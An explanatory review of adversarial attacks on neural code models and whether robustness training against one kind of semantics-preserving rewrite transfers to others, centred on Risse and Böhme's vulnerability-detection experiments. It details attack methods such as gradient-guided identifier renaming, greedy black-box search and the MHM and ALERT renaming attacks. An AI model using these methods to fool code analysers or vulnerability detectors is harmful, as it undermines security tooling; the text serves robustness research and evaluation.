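# Does robustness to one kind of code rewriting carry over to others in neural code models?

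## What are attack families, and how are code models trained against them?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a label, a name, a summary or more code. Developers know these models mainly as completion tools and coding agents, but research on their reliability has mostly used narrower tasks, where a prediction is clearly right or wrong. In method naming, the model receives the body of a function and predicts the name its author gave it. In vulnerability detection, it labels a function as vulnerable or safe. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. Code generation is more open-ended, because the model produces new code from a description or from the preceding lines.

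Researchers usually measure accuracy on the detection tasks and F1 on method naming. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed here over the words in a name. If the true name is `computeResult` and the model predicts `compute`, precision is 100% because the only predicted word is correct, and recall is 50% because the second word is missing.

Rewriting a program can change these models' predictions even when the program still does the same thing. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, give an example from code2vec, a model that names Java methods. It correctly named one method `compareTo`, but predicted `getCount` after they renamed a parameter from `other` to `var0`. Newer models also have this weakness. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on questions about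 the execution of short programs, but about 76.4% after the variables were renamed.

Researchers call such a rewrite a semantics-preserving transformation. An attack is a procedure that chooses one to make the model err. Training the model on rewritten programs reduces errors on the kind of rewrite used in training. Whether it also helps with other kinds is less clear, and depends partly on what the kinds have in common.

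### One function, four rewrites

An attack family is a group of transformations that change the same aspect of a program: names, inserted code, structure, or formatting and comments. The Java function below counts the positive numbers in an array.

```java
int countPositive(int[] values) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        if (values[i] > 0) {
            total = total + 1;
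        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

A parser turns this text into an abstract syntax tree, whose inner nodes are constructs such as the loop and the `if` and whose leaves are names and constants. Some code models take the program as a sequence of tokens, others as paths through the tree or as a graph, so the same rewrite can change one model's input drastically and leave another's unchanged.

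Identifier renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs. If `values` becomes `var0` and `total` becomes `var1`, seven tokens change, but the syntax tree keeps its shape because only the text of its leaves differs.

Code insertion adds statements that never run or do not affect the result. An attacker might put this line after the declaration of `total`:

```java
    String label = "none";
```

The original tokens all remain in the same order, but five new tokens shift the ones after them to later positions and add one small branch to the syntax tree.

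A structural rewrite replaces a construct with an equivalent one. Here the `for` loop becomes a `while` loop:

```java
    int i = 0;
    while (i < values.length) {
        if (values[i] > 0) {
            total = total + 1;
        }
        i++;
    }
```

All the names stay the same, but in the tree a `while` node replaces the `for` node, and the counter's initialization and update move. Reordering independent statements belongs to the same family but changes the tree less, since it swaps two branches without changing any nodes.

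A formatting change alters only white space, layout or comments:

```java
int countPositive(int[] values){int total=0; // running count
for(int i=0;i<values.length;i++){if(values[i]>0){total=total+1;}}
return total;}
```

The parser produces the same tree after a spacing change, so the change cannot affect a model built on the tree, such as code2vec. But it can affect language models, because they split text into subwords (fragments of a few characters) and the split depends on the spaces. For example, one rule in *TokDrift* (2025) inserts a single space between two neighbouring code tokens. This can merge or split subwords, so the model receives a different sequence.

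The boundaries between families are partly conventional. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) uses "formatting" only for spacing changes and classifies comment edits as dead code. Comments fit poorly with white space because they contain English that can mislead a model. *TREAT* (2025) found that misleading comments caused the largest drop of any rewrite it tested, 20.0%.

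Attack families have no fixed order of difficulty. Rabin and colleagues applied several transformations to Java methods, one place at a time, and counted how often a model's predicted method name changed. Of the models they tested, code2vec and code2seq use paths through the syntax tree, while GGNN is a graph network that also receives links showing how data flows between statements.

| Transformation | Family | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
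|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | names | 44.85% | 48.46% | 33.39% |
| Unused statement | insertion | 33.82% | 39.20% | 38.51% |
| Loop exchange | structure | 52.25% | 44.01% | 33.22% |
| Swap of two statements | structure | 65.35% | 43.27% | 29.02% |

Swapping two statements disturbs code2vec most and GGNN least. *Understanding the robustness of transformer-based code intelligence via code transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with insertions or deletions and identifier changes doing the most damage. The percentages in the table overstate the damage because they include changes from one wrong name to another. On methods that GGNN had originally named correctly, fewer than 9% of predictions changed under any transformation.

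### How an attack picks a rewrite

Each family contains thousands of possible rewrites, and attacks differ in how they select among them. The simplest attacks apply a transformation at random, or everywhere it fits, without checking how the model's output changes.

A black-box attack queries the model and uses its output, without access to its weights. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first tries structural edits and insertions proposed by a language model, then renames identifiers by greedy search. For each identifier, it takes 30 candidate names from other programs. It tries every candidate for every identifier not yet replaced, using one query each, and keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It repeats this with the remaining identifiers until the prediction flips,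 no identifiers are left, or two replacements in a row bring no improvement. The full attack needed about 906 queries per program on clone detection against CodeBERT, a widely used pretrained code model.

An attacker who has the weights can replace much of this trial and error with calculus. Ordinary training computes how the loss, the measure of error, responds to small changes in the weights. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss responds to the input. They represent a variable's name as a one-hot vector *v*, with one slot for each name in the vocabulary, a 1 in the slot of the current name and 0 elsewhere. One step of the attack is

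```
v' = v + η · ∇v J(θ, x, y)
```

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* the program, *y* the correct label and *η* the step size. The gradient with respect to *v*, written ∇*v*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The resulting vector *v'* has some value in every slot, so the attack picks the name with the highest value, substitutes it into the program, checks the prediction, and repeats if necessary. A targeted variant steps towards a wrong label that the attacker chooses. In one example, code2vec labelled a function `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After `array` was renamed to `ttypes`, it predicted the target label `contains` with a probability of 99.97%.

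The insertion attack of Yefet and colleagues uses the same method. It adds an unused variable declaration at the end of the function and then searches for a name for that variable. Declaring `int upperhexdigits` was enough to change the model's prediction for the sorting function to `escape`. This is close to a renaming attack on a variable the attacker added. If training against one of these attacks protects against the other, the reason could be that both search for a variable name, and the model may not have become less sensitive to surface form in general.

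Structural rewrites leave few choices for a gradient to guide, because a `for` loop either becomes a `while` loop or does not, and there is no name to choose. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) compared random and gradient-guided versions of each transformation, applied one at a time, on a sequence model with an F1 of 37.8 on the original programs. Renaming parameters lowered F1 by 0.3 points when random and 3.0 when guided. Adding dead code lowered it by 4.0 and 7.7 points, respectively. Unrolling a `while` loop did not lower it in either case.

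### Data augmentation and adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss smallest:

```
min_w  E_(x,y)~D [ L(w, x, y) ]
```

In this notation, which follows Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *w* stands for the weights, *x* for a program, *y* for its correct label, *D* for the distribution of labelled programs, *E* for the average over *D*, and *L* for the loss. The formula does not include rewritten programs.

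Data augmentation applies randomly chosen rewrites to the training programs. Let *Q* be the set of permitted rewrites, each with its details (the new name, the inserted text) filled in, and let *q(x)* be program *x* after rewrite *q*. The label *y* stays the same because the rewrite does not change the program's behaviour.

```
min_w  E_(x,y)~D  E_q~Q [ L(w, q(x), y) ]
```

Adversarial training replaces the average over rewrites with a maximum:

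```
min_w  E_(x,y)~D [ max_(q in Q) L(w, q(x), y) ]
```

This is the min-max objective, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted from earlier work on robust networks. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the rewrite that most increases the current model's loss. The defender then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, which is the outer minimization. Suppose three renamings of a program have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. Augmentation minimizes their average, 1.1, and any one step will probably sample one of the two low-loss renamings. Adversarial training minimizes the largest loss, 3.0. After the weights change, a different renaming may have the largest loss, so the attack has to run again.

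Nobody solves the inner maximum exactly, because a function with *n* arguments has roughly as many renamings as the vocabulary size raised to the power *n*, and vocabularies contain thousands of names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose *Q* may also contain sequences of transformations, prepare rewritten programs in advance with blanks for the free tokens, and use the gradient during training only to fill the blanks. Yefet and colleagues take a single attack step for each training program and minimise the ordinary and adversarial losses together, which makes training about three times slower. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which needs less computation because it trains the model normally first and then makes one pass over adversarial versions alone.

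Some training falls between the two methods in practice. Duan and colleagues attack a batch of programs once, add the results to the training data and fine-tune on the mixture. Those rewrites harmed the model as it was before fine-tuning, and they do not change as the model does. Ramakrishnan and colleagues liken an earlier defence against renaming, which also trained on stored adversarial examples, to augmentation. The distinction matters when two experiments disagree about transfer, because "adversarially trained" may mean a fresh attack at every step in one and a fixed set of examples in the other.

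Whatever the training method, the objective covers only the rewrites in *Q*. If *Q* contains only renamings, a model could in principle minimize the objective and still fail on every `while` loop. The mathematics doesn't rule out transfer to other rewrites either, so whether it occurs is an empirical question.

### Rewrites that change behaviour

Both training methods keep the label *y* after the rewrite, which is valid only if the program's behaviour stays the same. *Auto-SPT* (2025) states this condition formally by requiring that an oracle comparing any program with its transformed version always return "equivalent". Program equivalence is undecidable, so no algorithm can be such an oracle for all programs, and in practice tests or manual checks have to replace it.

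A rewriting rule can easily go wrong. If the body of the loop above contained a `continue` statement, the `for` version would still advance its counter, but the `while` version would skip `i++` and might never end.

Hort and colleagues found out how common such faults are when they tried to reuse published transformations. They collected 28 publications with 94 transformations and implemented 39 of the transformations, from four publications that shared code suitable for C and C++. They checked up to 20 rewritten functions by hand for each transformation and found changes in behaviour for 23 of the 39. One of the faulty transformations moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first loop that used it, so a later loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

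A single bad result was enough to fail a transformation, so 23 failures out of 39 does not mean that most rewritten programs were broken. The functions also came from a vulnerability dataset that the transformations' programmers may not have planned for, and some contained embedded assembly code. The figure is therefore probably too harsh a judgment of the original experiments, but it is a fair warning about reusing transformations, which transfer experiments often do when they train on one group's rewrites and test on another's. The 16 transformations that passed still changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases, so the models' weakness is not an artefact of faulty rules.

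Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) check more carefully than earlier work. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, they list ways a harmless-looking edit can change a program's behavior in a large code base. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for numbers but can change the result for strings. Even adding an unused variable can affect a program that inspects its own structure. They applied each of 14 transformations at every possible place in three Python projects and ran about 43,000 tests, and no outcomes changed. Tests cover only some inputs, and they call the result evidence rather than proof.

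The risk varies by family. In Duan and colleagues' static checks, 99.58% of renamings passed, as did 98.72% of dead-code insertions and 92.64% of control-structure replacements. The checker could not decide most of the remaining control-structure cases. When they ran the variants that could compile and execute, between 98.39% and 98.78% behaved as before.

Even a few transformations that change behaviour can matter for vulnerability detection, because the label depends on what the code does. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) manually checked 63 transformations and found 58 fully equivalent. The other five changed only the handling of NULL, the value for a missing pointer. In one of them, a compression library that used to crash when it received no compressor name now fell back on a default. The paper accepts these five as behaviour-preserving because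 its test inputs never reach the changed NULL handling. A detector that looks for crashes might reasonably label the two versions of the library differently, and a robustness score would count that as an error.

### The dominance of renaming

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that test code models with behaviour-preserving rewrites, and counted 121 distinct transformations. Identifier renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead-code insertion in 64.5%, control-flow changes in 58%, and comment changes in fewer than a tenth. White-space edits are grouped under "miscellaneous". Hort and colleagues similarly found variable renaming in 25 of 28 publications. Renaming is easy to apply and comparatively safe, which may partly explain its popularity.

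Asgari and colleagues suggest that renaming and insertion are also popular because they give an attacker the most freedom to plant something deceptive. The studies are also spread unevenly across tasks. Clone detection and method naming each account for 29% of them and vulnerability detection for 13.5%, while the review lists code generation as a task that still needs work. Its search ended in September 2024 and excluded papers that deal only with data augmentation, so the shares describe how researchers test models better than how they train them. They still give a fair idea of where to expect more or less evidence on transfer.

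That evidence can be arranged in a table, with a row for each family used in training and a column for each family used in testing. With four families, the table has sixteen cells. The four on the diagonal show robustness gains within a family, which are not guaranteed because attacks in the same family can differ greatly, as random and gradient-guided renaming do. The other twelve show cross-family transfer, meaning a gain in robustness to one family that comes from training on another.

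Each cell is the accuracy of the specially trained model on rewritten test programs minus the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on rewrites from the same attack. Without the subtraction, a model trained against renaming may seem to have gained robustness to loop unrolling when unrolling barely hurts the ordinary model either. Clean accuracy should be reported beside each cell too, since a model can become more robust by ignoring useful information. In an extreme version of this, Yefet and colleagues replaced every variable name with the same placeholder in training and testing. Renaming variables cannot fool such a model, but this result doesn't show how the model would react to a restructured loop. The experiments on transfer need to establish which of the sixteen cells show a gain and how large it is.

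## Does training on one transformation help against a different one?

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained vulnerability detectors on code rewritten with each of eleven transformations and tested them on code rewritten with the others. By their account, earlier experiments had stayed within one kind of rewrite, for example by training on gradient-guided renaming and testing on random renaming. They found that, on average, training on a different transformation from the one used in testing did not help. The detectors did slightly worse than after ordinary training, though part of that deficit may have little to do with robustness.

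The early version of the study, *Limits of Machine Learning* (2023), covers three models and includes an experiment with adversarial training. The final version, published at USENIX Security in 2024, covers six models but omits that experiment.

### Six detectors and eleven transformations

Risse and Böhme fine-tuned the six models, all Transformers already pretrained on large collections of code, to estimate the probability that a function contains a vulnerability. Five of them (UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart and CodeBERT) came from the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. Risse and Böhme added the sixth, GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT whose pretraining also uses data flow.

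The main dataset, Devign, is also part of CodeXGLUE and has about 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Of these, 45.6% are labeled "vulnerable". About 21,000 functions are for training and 2,700 for testing, and the measure is accuracy. The other dataset, VulDeePecker, contains C and C++ samples, mainly with buffer and resource-management errors. Only 28.7% are vulnerable, so the main measure is F1 for the "vulnerable" label. Risse and Böhme removed duplicates from VulDeePecker and replaced words that revealed the label, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function.

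Two of the eleven transformations change names, one by giving the parameters random names and the other by renaming the function. Two insert code, either a block that never runs or an extra function and a call to it. Two change structure, by reordering the parameters or by moving the function's body into a separate function. Four affect only comments or white space, by inserting a comment, pasting code from the training set into a comment, deleting all comments, or adding white space. The eleventh picks one of these ten at random for each function.

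None of the eleven transformations replaces a loop or a condition with an equivalent one, so the study has limited coverage of structural rewrites. It also defines "semantics-preserving" more loosely than usual, requiring only that the vulnerability label stay correct. For example, reordering a function's parameters would break every caller that still passes them in the old order, but it meets this definition because any overflow inside the function would still be there.

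### Algorithm 1

Risse and Böhme call their measuring procedure Algorithm 1. It needs a model, a training set, a test set and a list of transformations.

1. Train the model on the original training set and score it on the original test set.
2. Apply one transformation to every function in the test set and score the same model again.
3. Apply that transformation to every function in the training set, train a new model on the result, and score it on the test set from step 2.
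4. Score the new model on test sets rewritten with each of the other transformations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every transformation and average the results.

Let *s(a, b)* be the score of a model trained on code with transformation *a* and tested on code with transformation *b*, where 0 stands for the original code. The three outputs are then

```
test-only change                 = mean over j         of  s(0, j) − s(0, 0)
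same-transformation change       = mean over k         of  s(k, k) − s(0, 0)
different-transformation change  = mean over k, j ≠ k  of  s(k, j) − s(0, 0)
```

With eleven transformations, the first two formulas each average 11 differences, and the last averages 110. Each model needs twelve training runs per dataset, one on the original code and eleven on transformed code. A run lasts ten epochs (passes over the training set), and the comparison uses the highest accuracy from any epoch. Using the highest accuracy probably inflates all the scores a little, including those for a different transformation.

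All three outputs use the ordinary model on the original test set as their reference point. Measuring transfer requires comparing two models on the same transformed test set, by averaging *s(k, j)* − *s(0, j)* over the 110 pairs, which are the off-diagonal cells of the train-by-test table. Each test transformation *j* occurs equally often among these pairs, so the average equals the different-transformation change minus the test-only change. Subtracting the test-only change from the same-transformation change gives the average on the diagonal.

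Dividing either gain by the size of the original loss gives the restored fraction:

```
restored fraction = (change after special training − test-only change) / |test-only change|
```

The value is 1 if training on transformed code recovers all the performance lost to the transformation, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if the loss grows.

### Results on CodeXGLUE

UniXcoder's accuracy on the original CodeXGLUE test set is 0.693. Transforming only the test set lowers it by 0.043 on average, which is about 116 more errors in 2,700 functions. Training on the same transformation reduces the loss to 0.011, or about 30 errors, which is about 74% smaller. Training on a different transformation does not help. The loss is then 0.050, or about 135 errors, which is about 16% more than when the model is trained on the original code.

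| Model | Clean accuracy | Test set only | Same transformation in training | Different transformation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | −0.043 | −0.011 | −0.050 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | −0.022 | −0.014 | −0.030 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.021 |
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | −0.034 | −0.000 | −0.040 |
| VulBERTa | 0.639 | −0.017 | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| PLBart | 0.633 | −0.021 | −0.007 | −0.026 |

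All six models follow this pattern. On average, training on the same transformation restores 69.0% of the lost accuracy, and training on a different one makes the loss 30.2% larger.

In absolute terms, the average loss in accuracy grows from 0.025 to 0.032, a difference of about 19 functions in the test set. The standard error of a single accuracy near 0.65 on 2,700 functions is about 0.009, so a gap of 0.007 in one model would be weak evidence of a real difference. All six models moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, although they share a test set and are not independent. The losses are also larger when compared with how little the detectors improve on a trivial baseline. A detector that always answered "safe" would score about 0.54. UniXcoder scores only about 0.15 higher, and the transformations remove more than a quarter of that improvement.

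On CodeXGLUE, the extra harm from training on a different transformation almost disappears if one averages F1 scores instead of accuracies. The loss in F1 is 0.021 with ordinary training and 0.022 with a different transformation in training. In the second case, recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags) is 0.023 higher than for the ordinary model on original code. But the false positive rate (the share of safe functions that the model flags) rises by 0.053, compared with 0.035 when only the test set changes. Models trained on a different transformation seem to label more functions as vulnerable, which lowers their accuracy but hardly affects F1. Such training improves neither accuracy nor F1 on average.

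### VulDeePecker and the averaging of ratios

Risse and Böhme report more striking percentages for VulDeePecker. Training on the same transformation restores 66.2% of the lost F1, while training on a different one makes the loss 77.5% larger. However, the average F1 loss grows only from 0.043 to 0.059, or by roughly a third.

The two descriptions differ because the headline figure is an average of ratios. Risse and Böhme divided each model's extra loss by its original loss and averaged the six results, so a model that originally lost almost nothing can contribute a huge percentage.

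| Model | Test set only | Same transformation in training | Different transformation in training | Growth of the loss with a different transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −0.028 | −0.012 | −0.054 | +93% |
| CoTexT | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.020 | +233% |
| GraphCodeBERT | −0.093 | −0.006 | −0.091 | −2% |
| CodeBERT | −0.045 | −0.007 | −0.082 | +82% |
| VulBERTa | −0.082 | −0.009 | −0.073 | −11% |
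| PLBart | −0.014 | −0.007 | −0.035 | +150% |

CoTexT has the largest percentage and the smallest original loss. Rounding alone makes that percentage unreliable. A loss shown as 0.006 could be anywhere from 0.0055 to 0.0065, which puts the growth between about 200% and 270%. The same problem affects the early version of the study, where the average growth on VulDeePecker was 97.4% even though the combined loss of its three models rose by only a quarter.

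The published averages, 66.2% restored and 77.5% larger losses, also don't quite match the final table, whose rows average about 62% and 91%. Replacing the CoTexT and VulBERTa rows with those from *Limits of Machine Learning* reproduces the published averages exactly, so they probably predate the table's last update. The discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it is another reason to rely on the absolute losses.

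Training on a different transformation slightly improves GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, the two models that had lost the most performance. They gain 0.002 and 0.009, compared with 0.087 and 0.073 from training on the same transformation. CodeBERT, which had the next largest loss, gets much worse after training on a different transformation. The evidence that such training does harm is therefore mixed on this dataset, but every model except CoTexT does much better after training on the same transformation than on a different one. CoTexT gains nothing from either.

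### Less robust, or less accurate everywhere?

A larger loss may have a cause other than greater sensitivity to rewriting. In Algorithm 1, augmentation replaces every function in the training set with its rewritten copy. A detector fine-tuned on functions without comments, for example, sees no comments during fine-tuning. If the test set then has inserted comments, its functions differ from the fine-tuning data in both the inserted comments and the ordinary ones.

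Each entry in the different-transformation average can be split accordingly:

```
s(k, j) − s(0, 0) = [ s(k, j) − s(k, 0) ]  +  [ s(k, 0) − s(0, 0) ]
                         sensitivity              clean cost
```

The sensitivity term is how far the specially trained model's accuracy falls below its own accuracy on original code when transformation *j* appears in the test set. The clean cost is the change in accuracy on original code caused by training on transformed code.

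An appendix to the study charts the average sensitivity for each test transformation, and Risse and Böhme describe the results as very similar to those for ordinarily trained models. If sensitivity has hardly changed, most of the extra loss on CodeXGLUE must come from lower accuracy on untransformed (clean) code. Training on the wrong transformation would then leave the model about as fragile as before and slightly less accurate on both clean and transformed code. This is only an inference, because the study does not tabulate the clean accuracy of the specially trained models, but it suggests that "no transfer" is a safer reading than "negative transfer".

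Training on original and rewritten programs together might avoid the loss of performance on unmodified programs. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned on such a mixture and saw no noticeable loss. They also report better robustness across attacks, but they tested on fixed sets of examples made in advance, which is an easier test than a new attack on the fine-tuned model.

### A random mixture with one transformation left out

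Risse and Böhme also trained on a mix of transformations. They held back one of the ten basic transformations for testing and applied one of the other nine, chosen at random, to each training function. Each of the nine would therefore appear in roughly 2,300 of the 21,000 training functions.

Training on this mixture restored part of the lost accuracy in all six models on CodeXGLUE. It helped more than training on a single different transformation, but less than training on the tested one. Risse and Böhme present these results in a chart and give no average to compare with the 69.0%.

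The improvement could come from the variety of transformations in training, or more simply from their similarity, since holding one out often leaves a similar one in the mixture. For example, a model tested on functions with training code pasted into comments has still trained on functions with other inserted comments, and a model tested on renamed functions has seen renamed parameters. Risse and Böhme expected an intermediate result for this reason.

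The mixture also stays closer to ordinary code than most single transformations do. Some of its functions differ from the originals only in extra white space, and deleting the comments from a function that has none leaves it unchanged. Training on the mixture may therefore hurt performance on unmodified code less, which would raise the score on every test set without making the model less sensitive to the held-out transformation.

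Telling these explanations apart would require holding out a whole family of transformations, for instance by removing all four comment and white-space transformations from training and testing on each of them. Reporting accuracy on untransformed code alongside the results would show how much of the gain comes only from a smaller drop in that accuracy.

### What the average of 110 pairs contains

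The different-transformation average only partly measures transfer between families. Of its 110 train-test pairs, 72, or about two thirds, train on one family and test on another. Another 18 use two transformations from the same family, mostly because four of the ten basic transformations deal with comments or white space. The remaining 20 involve the random choice among all ten. When that mixture is in the training set, about a tenth of the training functions already have the transformation used in the test.

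If anything, the overlap should make transfer look better, since it gives the model some practice on the tested transformation or a similar one, so it cannot easily explain why the average shows no gain. But an average near zero could still include some pairs where training helps and others where it harms. Risse and Böhme do not report results for each pair. Their appendix gives results for each test transformation, averaged over all the training transformations, so it cannot show, for example, whether training on renamed parameters helps against an inserted function. Someone could probably recover the figures for each pair from the code and results they have released.

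Many of those cells leave little room for improvement. White-space changes lower the ordinary models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, and renaming and comment removal lower it by about one point or less. Together these make up four of the ten basic transformations. No training method can recover much accuracy in these cells, but a model can still lose clean accuracy there, which lowers the average.

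The larger losses come from three transformations:

- Reordering the parameters costs between 2.3 and 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model.
- Adding an extra function and a call to it costs between 1.8 and 18.1 points.
- Pasting training code into comments costs between 2.1 and 11.5 points.

Results for these three alone would be more informative about transfer than the overall average. The models also have different weaknesses. Moving the body into a separate function seriously harms only CodeBERT's performance, and inserting a simple comment hurts UniXcoder's far more than the others'.

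Renaming had a small effect here, but in the method-naming results, renaming a variable changed between a third and a half of the predictions. Part of the difference arises because a change in accuracy is a net figure, in which newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones, whereas the method-naming figures counted every change. The tasks also differ, since variable names are often clues to what a method should be called but need not indicate whether it has an overflow. An attack that searches for the most harmful name could reduce accuracy more than the random tokens used here.

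*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tests models on four structural rewrites of conditions, loops and comparisons. Negating a condition and adjusting its branches to match lowered performance by 15.8% on average, while expanding a conditional branch lowered it by only 1.3%. UniXcoder lost just 0.1% on average over the four rewrites, although it had the largest loss of all six models in Risse and Böhme's CodeXGLUE experiment. The datasets differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, how robust a model appears, and therefore how much performance training could restore, depends heavily on which transformations are averaged.

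### Fixed rewrites and adversarial ones

Algorithm 1 rewrites the training set once, before training begins, so the model sees the same rewritten copy of each function in all ten epochs. This is a weak form of data augmentation, and the results should be read as such. Adversarial training uses harder examples that change during training, so it might transfer better.

The early version of the study briefly tested this by training models adversarially with the method of Yefet and colleagues, which inserts a variable declaration with an optimised name, and then measuring accuracy on the eleven ordinary transformations. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy changed by 0.002 for VulBERTa, −0.014 for CoTexT and 0.0 for PLBart. *Limits of Machine Learning* therefore found no useful transfer from adversarial training either. This is thin evidence because it covers only one attack and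 three models, and the paper acknowledges that other adversarial methods might behave differently.

The transformations are also rather mechanical. Risse and Böhme used a simple language model, which predicts each token from the one before it, to measure how natural the rewritten code looks. By that measure, only parameter renaming made the code more surprising than the original. But the measure depends only on neighbouring tokens, so it would not detect that every function in a dataset has the same kind of odd insertion. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* criticises hand-made obfuscations in general because they often leave recognisable patterns that a tool can remove.

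Risse and Böhme accept part of this criticism. Standardising all identifiers before training, for instance, would make a detector immune to their renamings. They reply that the transformations are only a tool for exposing overfitting, and that anyone testing a new detector can substitute others. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but a fixed pattern is probably easier to learn than a varied one, and the 69.0% restored on the diagonal may partly reflect that.

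### Noisy labels and unrelated features

The labels are another weakness. Risse and Böhme manually checked 100 CodeXGLUE functions labelled "vulnerable". They found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. They argue that better labels would change the absolute scores but leave the comparison between training methods roughly intact. That seems reasonable, since the same wrong labels affect all three outputs. But a model trained on wrong labels may rely more on incidental features of the code, so a cleaner dataset might show less overfitting.

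A single function may not have a correct label, because whether it is vulnerable can depend on how other code calls it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, report that nine in ten papers on learned vulnerability detection from the previous five years define the task as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. They conclude that this task is ill-defined, and that models can reach high accuracy on datasets built for it without detecting any vulnerabilities.

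Another experiment in the original study supports that suspicion. Risse and Böhme paired the vulnerable CodeXGLUE functions with their repaired versions and tested whether the detectors could tell them apart. After ordinary training, the six models had an average accuracy of 0.434, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In the early version of the study, which used three models, the average was 0.518 before training on transformed code and 0.517 after. So training that restored accuracy on rewritten code did not make the detectors better at recognising the vulnerability itself. This matters for transfer because a model that detected the flaw itself should be unaffected by harmless rewrites, including those missing from its training set.

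### Tests on newer detectors

The six detectors are small by current standards; the largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. Several later studies use this kind of test on larger models, but they transform only the test set, so they don't measure how training on one transformation affects performance on the same transformation or a different one. For example, *LLMxCPG* (2025) tests the robustness of a detector built on large language models using one transformation from each of Risse and Böhme's categories.

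In a setting closer to the original, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven transformations, including renamed parameters, unreachable code, comments and white space. Without training in step-by-step reasoning, the models still did worse on rewritten code. Adding that training reduced this drop but made the models miss more vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that larger detectors have this weakness, but because none of the training sets contained transformed code, it doesn't test whether training on one transformation would help against another.

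The larger models also fail on repaired functions. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached 81.28% accuracy when the safe functions in the test were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. When the safe functions were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, its accuracy was 58.13%, and it flagged 94.38% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. Larger size alone is evidently not enough to make its predictions depend on the flaw instead of the surrounding code.

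A full replication would require retraining each model for every transformation, which takes a lot of computing. Risse and Böhme's experiments took about 60 days on a single A100 graphics processor, even with models this small. Researchers also can't always reuse other groups' transformations, because nine of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected did not share their code.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) shows that a large train-by-test design is feasible for code generation. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned 198 models from six base models, using 32 altered training sets, and prepared 26 altered test sets. But the alterations were typing errors, synonyms and rephrasings in the English task descriptions, so the experiment measures robustness to the wording of a request, not to rewritten programs.

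## Does training against one attack help against other attacks of the same family?

"Transfer" can mean two things in this research. A model trained on renamed variables may be tested on rewritten loops, which are a new transformation, or on a new renaming attack that chooses names differently, which uses the same transformation. Risse and Böhme tested new transformations and found no average gain. Researchers who develop attacks more often test a new attack that uses a familiar transformation. They find gains, although many of their tests overstate them.

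Most of the evidence comes from renaming attacks, each of which uses a search procedure to pick names from a pool of candidates. A better search finds more of the harmful names already in the pool, while a different pool can produce programs unlike any in training.

### How MHM and ALERT choose names

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced MHM, short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier. In each round, MHM picks a random identifier declared in the program and a random replacement from a vocabulary, giving every name the same chance. It queries the model on the renamed program and accepts the change with probability

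```
min( 1, (1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old) )
```

where *p_old* and *p_new* are the model's probabilities for the correct label before and after the change. Suppose *p_old* is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for wrong labels. A renaming that lowers the probability to 0.80 doubles the share of wrong labels, so MHM always accepts it. A renaming that raises it to 0.95 halves that share, and MHM accepts it half of the time. Accepting some bad changes keeps the search from getting stuck on a set of names that no single replacement can improve.

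Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, objected that MHM's names look wrong to programmers. In a function that checks whether a buffer is empty, MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while their attack, ALERT, renamed it to `queue`. ALERT hides the name, uses a pretrained code model to generate 60 candidates for each occurrence, and keeps the 30 whose internal representations are closest to the original's. Four programmers rated the naturalness of the new names at about 4 out of 5 for ALERT and about 2 for MHM, on a scale starting at 1.

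ALERT's search is also more systematic. It ranks the variables by how much the probability of the correct label falls when it hides each one, then replaces them in that order by greedy search. If the prediction still hasn't flipped, it runs a genetic algorithm that recombines different sets of replacements, adds random changes and keeps the most harmful results.

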